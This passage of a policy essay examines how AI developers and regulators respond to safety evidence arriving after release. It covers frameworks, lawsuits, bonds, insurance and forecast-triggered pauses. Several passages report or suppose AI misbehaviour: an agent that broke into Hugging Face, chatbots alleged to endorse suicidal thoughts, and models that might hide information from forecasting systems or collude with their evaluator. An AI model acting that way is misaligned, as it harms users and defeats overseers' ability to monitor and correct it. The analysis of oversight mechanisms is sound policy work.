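A June executive order has since asked developers to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Early access will not help with evidence that only appears after release. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that it works as licensing in practice.

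### What three companies promise

The laws leave companies much discretion, so it matters what each has promised to do if later evidence contradicts its decision to release a model.

Anthropic used to have the clearest rules for responding to safety evidence that arrives after release. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards, it would add temporary protections at once. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the proper safeguards were ready. A third version, published in February 2026, replaced much of this if-then structure with risk reports, due every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals. The reports can include evidence that arrives after release, and outsiders can compare one report with the next. Through them, Anthropic commits more to explaining its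 view of the risk than to responding in any particular way.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model, such as the release of its weights, means the old assessment no longer applies. This requirement covers OpenAI's own changes better than it covers unfavorable findings from outside the company. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the company said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It now also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

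A safety case can handle late evidence well if it states its assumptions. Suppose OpenAI argues that a model is safe for staff to use because a monitor catches 95% of serious misbehaviour. If a later test puts the figure at 60%, anyone with the document can see which step of the argument has failed. How much this helps depends on whether someone is then obliged to reopen the case, and whether people outside the company can read it.

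Google DeepMind also relies on safety cases. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provides for reviewing the safety case after release and updating safeguards as threats change. If a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to share information with the authorities, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model.

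None of the three developers now specifies in advance a result that would be enough on its own to make it withdraw a released model. Anthropic came closest to doing so in 2024. The EU Code's requirements go further than the developers' own documents, and all three have accepted them as signatories, at least for models they offer in Europe.

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a newer pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The pledge was an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A company that hosts its model can already switch it off, as Anthropic showed in June, but there is still no agreement about when it must.

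### Loosened and missed commitments

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change also ended its best-known promise, which was to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. Anthropic said it would still consider a delay if it were leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

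Kaplan's argument has some force for training, because a pause by one company might only let a less careful one take the lead. It is weaker for recalling a released model. If the model is helping people commit crimes, withdrawing it stops that help unless they can easily switch to an equally capable rival. Sometimes they can, as Anthropic's own tests suggested about the flaws behind the June order.

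OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed and say publicly what it is doing. CADE reports that the AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses at the taskforce's July meeting and stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The concern is reasonable, because if every company may match the least careful one, a single bad release can loosen the rules for all of them.

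Missed commitments have mostly involved documents that came late or not at all. A report published after release can't serve as a prediction. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that the early version was experimental and that it was meeting its commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Both replies depend on how the companies classified their own models.

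In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the protections to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

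OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that independence, so it relied on proxy tests. Whether the company had kept its promise therefore depended on those tests and on a sentence that only OpenAI could interpret with confidence. A regulator will face the same problem whenever it enforces a framework that a company wrote. Clearer wording would have made the promise easier to enforce, but that also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

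The table sets out who owes what. The entries for New York apply from 1 January 2027.

| Duty | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Companies' own promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Monitor the model after release and give outside testers access | Assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Assess severe risks under a published framework | Anthropic: regular risk reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: safety cases |
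| Report | Incidents within 2 to 15 days; updated reports on top models every six months, with exceptions | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; confidential summaries on internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | System cards and similar documents, sometimes late or missing |
| Predict | When a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, with no scoring | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing fixed; OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 by choice |
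| Correct | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the risk becomes unacceptable | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework | Reassess and add safeguards; no fixed result that forces withdrawal |
| Pay | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing |

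## Attaching consequences to late results

In its release memo, the invented chatbot company promised to restrict its next model if the hospital study found that the chatbot had harmed people in crisis. The promise cost nothing in April. By the following spring, the next model had millions of users, and other companies had built products on it. Suppose restricting it would lose the company $80 million in sales, while breaking the promise would lose it $30 million in goodwill. The company may have been sincere in April, but it would now be $50 million better off breaking its word. Economists call such a promise *time-inconsistent*. It becomes believable if an outsider can impose a penalty of more than $50 million for breaking it.

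The memo applied the penalty to the next model because the company planned to replace the one that the study would assess. A late result can only affect the models, money or permissions that the developer still has when it arrives. Restricting a new model for an old one's faults is unfair if the two have little in common. But if the result shows that the developer's tests missed a harm, and the developer relied on the same tests for its current model, there is less reason to trust that model too. Financial penalties don't depend on whether the two models are similar, because the developer pays for what the old model did.

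| Instrument | Who acts | On what proof | How soon | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed trigger | The developer, or a regulator if it fails to | A measurement crosses a registered limit | Days after the result | Choose a measure that moves late, or stop measuring |
| Expiring permission | The regulator, but only to renew it | The developer has to show that the product is safe | On the expiry date | Win one extension after another |
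| Bond | Whoever holds the money | The result of a named study | When the study reports, perhaps after years | Back the bond with nothing but its own promise |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Its own estimate of the risk, then actual claims | At each renewal, and after a claim | Hide information, or buy cover that excludes the worst risks |
| Liability in court | Injured people or a state | Usually that the product caused the injury | Usually years | Run out of money |
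| Delayed executive pay | The company's board | A bad result or misconduct | Any time before the payment date | Raise salaries to compensate |

### Triggers

A trigger sets in advance what should happen after a given result. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold bonds that automatically lose their value if the bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below a set level. Credit Suisse's trigger level was 7%, and its capital stood at 14.1% at the end of 2022. Less than three months later, customers had withdrawn so much money that the Swiss government arranged a takeover, and the trigger level had still not been reached. The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bonds under a different clause, and a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful in 2025.

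An AI developer could choose a similarly slow measure, such as confirmed deaths. A trigger works better if it uses the earliest measurement that tracks the harm. It also works better if it leads to a small, reversible step, so that a false alarm does little damage. For example, if harmful replies pass 10 in 100,000, the developer might have three days to move people in crisis to the older model. The step should also be automatic. The FDA took 49 months to remove the drug Makena partly because a failed trial did not automatically end its approval.

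### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission gives the company a reason to supply evidence quickly, because the product leaves the market if the evidence doesn't arrive in time. Under an ordinary permission, the product stays on sale while people argue about the evidence.

European drug regulators grant conditional approvals that last only a year unless renewed. They granted 30 in the scheme's first ten years and revoked none. Even an expiry date can have little force. Translarna, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, received conditional approval in 2014. In September 2023 the regulator's scientific committee recommended against renewing it, but the European Commission did not end the approval until March 2025. The drug stayed on sale during the dispute, so the expiry date gave the company little reason to hurry.

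Governments mostly don't license AI models, so they usually have no license to let expire when a bad result arrives late. They could start by requiring renewable permission for narrower activities, such as offering a companion chatbot to children. If that permission is issued to the developer rather than for a specific model, a bad result about last year's model can still count at renewal.

### Waymo and the freeways

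California narrowed a permission in this way on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Both incidents happened within days of the order.

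Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing. The DMV acted because the fault kept recurring. After its cars entered construction zones in May, Waymo paused freeway rides in four cities, updated its software and resumed in late July. When the problem returned, the DMV called it an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving elsewhere too, having allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

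The DMV acted before a worker was killed. It would have learned little from Waymo's overall crash record, which covers city streets and is far better than that of human drivers. A car entering a closed lane is a fairly direct proxy for hitting someone there. The DMV also let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets. In contrast, the US government's export order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

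The DMV could be this precise because of rules it had adopted in April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather. The rules also require companies to report the miles they drive, which could eventually let outsiders calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors in California.

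To return to freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. News reports of the order mention no numerical standard. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need 3,000 closures without an error, by the rule of three. Waymo might collect some of these with a safety driver on board, since the order covers only its permits for deployment and driverless testing. Without a published standard, the public can't tell whether Waymo's next return to freeways will be based on better evidence than its return in July.

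### How a bond would work

A *bond* is money that a company deposits in advance and gets back if things go well. In the earlier release example, the public as a whole would break even at a 20% chance of harm, but the developer would lose nothing by releasing a model it knew to be harmful. A bond can move the developer's break-even point to 20%.

All of the following numbers are invented. Releasing early is worth $20 million to the developer, and if the model proves harmful it will pay $20 million in damages. To release early, it has to deposit $64 million for two years, while researchers follow users. The study detects a harmful model 75% of the time and never condemns a harmless one. The developer borrows the deposit at an interest rate five percentage points above what the deposit earns, so holding the bond costs $3.2 million a year. If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, the developer's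 expected cost in millions of dollars is

20*p* + (0.75 × 64)*p* + (2 × 3.2) = 68*p* + 6.4.

This equals the $20 million gain when *p* is 20%.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Expected damages | Expected loss of the bond | Interest | Total, compared with a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 13.2: release |
| 20% | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 20.0: break even |
| 30% | 6.0 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 26.8: wait |

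The regulator doesn't need to know *p*, because the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else and the bond gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. But the regulator needs reasonable estimates of the other numbers. If the study took four years, the interest would double and the break-even point would fall to about 11%, so the bond would block some worthwhile releases. If the study wrongly classified 5% of harmless models as harmful, the bond would also cost the maker of a harmless model $3.2 million on average.

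A bond cannot cover damage that far exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose at most the $10 billion it has. A bond covering all the damage would need to be a hundred times the company's worth. Fines and lawsuits have the same limit, and lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*.

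### What coal mines did with their bonds

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig. The state returns the money in stages as the company fills in the pit, replants the land and shows that the plants survive for at least five years, or ten in dry regions. Returning the money in stages suits late evidence because the company can't get it all back when the site first looks finished.

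The weak point was an exception that let financially strong-seeming companies offer *self-bonds*, meaning their own promise to pay. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had promised $411 million for its Wyoming mines. Wyoming settled for a priority claim to $61 million, since insisting on a full bond could have closed the mines. Two other large coal companies with self-bonds went bankrupt within a year. Wyoming was lucky that the company that took over Alpha's mines replaced the promise with bonds from outside insurers. In 2018 the GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding.

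A leading AI developer would probably ask for the same exception, arguing that it could obviously pay. A regulator should refuse, because the developer is most likely to run short of money when its models have turned out badly.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has a reason to examine a product before anything goes wrong, and it can charge a careless company more. The Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. Each site now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

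The private insurance worked well in its main test. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers began paying the living costs of evacuated families within days, and they eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has been expensive enough to need the shared fund. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was much larger. The operator had to carry 120 billion yen of cover, and compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. The Japanese government took control of the company and lent it money to keep the payments going.

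The shared fund is an interesting approach for AI because there are only a few leading developers. If each had to help pay for a disaster caused by any of them, they would all have a reason to object when one was careless, but also a reason to help one another play down an accident.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are few claims for AI. They could instead use developers' forecasting records, charging a developer more if its measured rates of harm had often been double its forecasts. This wouldn't help much with catastrophes, because no developer has a useful record of forecasting them.

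### What injured people have to prove

Courts can impose liability without a new agency, and juries can respond to harms that no regulator listed. But in most American civil cases, an injured person has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Late evidence about AI will often be statistical, which can make that impossible to show.

In the earlier example, 7% of users became dependent on a chatbot, compared with 5% of similar people who used a healthier version. The chatbot's design accounts for two of every seven dependent users, so the chance that it caused any particular user's dependence is 29% (2 ÷ 7). Every one of these users could lose in court, even though the company harmed some of them. The chance that the product caused the average user's dependence passes 50% only if the product more than doubles the risk.

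Even the painkiller Vioxx fell slightly short of this. In the trial that ended its sales, 3.5% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo, so the drug accounted for 46% of the cases among patients taking it (1.6 ÷ 3.5). Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury before it agreed to its $4.85 billion settlement. A court could instead make the AI company pay 29% of every dependent user's loss, which would match the total harm it caused, but American courts seldom do this.

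Chatbots leave better evidence than drugs in one respect, because a chat log records exactly what the model told a user, and a drug leaves no record of how it affected a particular patient. The log may be persuasive evidence if the model encouraged a specific act, but it is much less useful for a gradual harm such as dependence.

Time limits are another obstacle. In California, people generally have two years to sue over an injury or death. If the hospital study appears a year after someone's death, the family has about a year left. Courts sometimes start the two-year period later, when a person could reasonably have discovered the cause, but victims can't count on this.

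A company may also have no money left to pay a successful claimant. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has paid recent claimants about 5% of the value it assigns to their claims.

### The lawsuits over chatbot harms

The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the family would have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the death, but not that OpenAI had been careless.

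In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle the Raine case together with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Raine concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT two weeks after the judge's order, so any ruling will come too late to change how that model treats ChatGPT's users.

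Several of OpenAI's early defences have failed or remain undecided. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Stan reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) that courts have rejected Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defence for chatbots. Another chatbot company, Character.AI, has settled.

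OpenAI is also defending a suit by the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In a case like this, a registered forecast could show that a company foresaw a kind of harm, even if it could not foresee a particular attack.

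At least eleven states have sued OpenAI as well. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas and Oregon followed (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*; Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state bringing this kind of claim generally has to show that a company misled the public, which is easier than proving what caused a particular death.

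As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. But courts can act quickly when the danger comes from one known person. In April a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT, and four days later the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account after learning of the situation.

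### When honesty becomes evidence

The states' complaints also show why a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

Registered predictions carry the same risk. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would give unsafe help with self-harm in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies. A lawyer could tell a jury that OpenAI expected 55 such replies in every million and released the model anyway. A rival that made no forecast would not face this argument. The lawyer would have no reason to add that the previous model's rate was about the same, or that the measured rate was lower than the forecast.

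Casper and colleagues see an advantage in documents that courts can obtain, because a developer that has to record dangers has more reason to deal with them. This works if the law requires the documents. When forecasting is voluntary, a developer can avoid the legal risk by not forecasting.

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. American law has several that encourage honesty. Courts don't accept a later repair as proof that a company was negligent, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. If pilots confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. Since 1995, securities law has protected companies from liability for incorrect financial forecasts if they labelled them as forecasts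 and gave meaningful warnings. Some courts have read that law as protecting even forecasts the company knew were false, which an AI version should rule out.

A safe harbour for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a registered forecast as proof of negligence if the developer filed it before release, measured the outcome as promised and published the result on time. The developer would lose the protection if it lied in the forecast, hid data or ignored a trigger. Plaintiffs could still use everything else, including the measured rate of harm and the company's emails. The rule would deprive some victims of useful evidence, but without it much of that evidence might never exist. The rule should not protect the decision to release, or a developer could forecast a terrible rate of harm and treat the forecast as permission to release the model.

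### Delayed executive pay

The people who approve a release may have collected their bonuses and left before anyone knows whether they were right. Banks had the same problem when loans went bad years after they had paid the bonuses. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses, and later extended the delay to as much as seven years for the most senior. In 2025 they cut it to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

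Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The board eventually took back about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf. The first $41 million was easy to recover because it was delayed pay, in shares that Stumpf had not yet received. The Los Angeles Times had described the sales pressure in 2013, but the board acted only in 2016, after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal had reached Congress.

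An AI company could withhold a fifth of the bonuses its executives earn for a release until the results of the follow-up study are in. Executives could offset this by negotiating higher salaries, and a competitor could offer to replace whatever they would lose by leaving. Executives would also have a personal reason to want a favourable result, so nobody whose pay depends on it should control the measurements. The withheld payment should depend on whether the company measured and published what it promised and took the actions its triggers required. If it depended on a low rate of harm, executives would have a reason to choose a grader that missed harmful cases.

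### Acting on forecasts before harm occurs

None of these financial penalties is large enough to deter a company that could cause damage far beyond its own worth, so some people want authorities to act before the harm occurs. In November 2026, advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new frontier models, according to *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026). *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators pause development only when the forecast risk becomes too high.

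Under the proposal, a government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from different AI models. Each system would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability were high enough, frontier development would pause while people carried out a thorough audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

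Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biological safeguards. An incident would count only if the model was a substantial cause of it.

One advantage of this approach is that regulators could act before a model had demonstrated a dangerous ability. Another is that the rule for ending a pause would be set before the pause began. The US government had no such rule when it restricted Claude Fable 5.

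The main objection is that nobody knows whether AI systems can forecast catastrophes. In Abaluck's own analysis, the best models now do about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. Abaluck would test the systems on more frequent events, such as benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and would also use superforecasters until the systems matched them. But a system that predicts benchmark scores well may still predict epidemics poorly, and a few years without a disaster would hardly test its estimates.

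The threshold is also unsettled. Abaluck considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly unacceptable and leaves lower thresholds to further work. The choice would matter because risk estimates vary. In the biology surveys described earlier, specialists put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5% once models had certain abilities, while a different panel put the risk of a similar disaster in 2028 at 0.2%. The questions and dates differed, but a regulator with a 0.5% threshold might pause development based on the first estimate but not the second.

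Frequent forecasts also create false alarms. If each weekly forecast had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold through error alone, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Requiring the forecast to stay high for several weeks would help, but it would also delay the response to a real danger. Pausing the whole frontier is a drastic response to a noisy signal, so crossing the first threshold should lead to an audit rather than a pause.

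Abaluck acknowledges that developers could hide information from the forecasting systems and that models might learn to do so too. A developer's model could also collude with the system evaluating it. The proposed defences include a varied set of forecasting models whose identities developers don't know, audits of the information developers supply, and severe penalties for deliberate concealment, up to criminal charges. Abaluck also concedes that a forecast of high risk doesn't show which measure would reduce that risk.

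### The case against binding penalties

The most serious objection to penalties of any kind is that they encourage companies to conceal harm. A company that will lose $64 million if a study finds harm has a strong reason to influence the study, and a company liable for known dangers has a reason not to look for them. In 2023, after a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. It had withheld the worst part of the accident to protect its business, but its driverless service never recovered.

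Regulators can reduce this incentive by penalizing companies much more heavily for hiding a bad result than for the result itself, but they also need a way to discover what was hidden. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would help because employees often know what a company has left out.

Penalties can also drive useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over injuries to their children, and most manufacturers stopped making it, although it prevented far more harm than it caused. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates families without requiring them to prove fault. For some injuries that appear soon after vaccination, the fund presumes that the vaccine was the cause. It has paid more than $5 billion, and companies have continued to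 make vaccines.

A similar fund could compensate people harmed by chatbots, but a flat tax would give a careless developer no reason to improve. The tax would have to rise with each developer's measured rate of harm, which would restore some of the incentive to hide harm.

The bond example shows how penalties can favour large companies. Suppose a start-up has to borrow at a rate 15 percentage points above what the deposit earns, instead of 5. Its net interest on the same $64 million bond would be $19.2 million over two years, almost all of the $20 million it would gain by releasing early. Because of the higher borrowing rate alone, it could afford to release only if the chance of harm was below about 1%, while its larger competitor could release at anything below 20%.

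A regulator could require a smaller bond for models with few users, since these models can usually do less damage. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a start-up that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large developer and has less money to pay for it.
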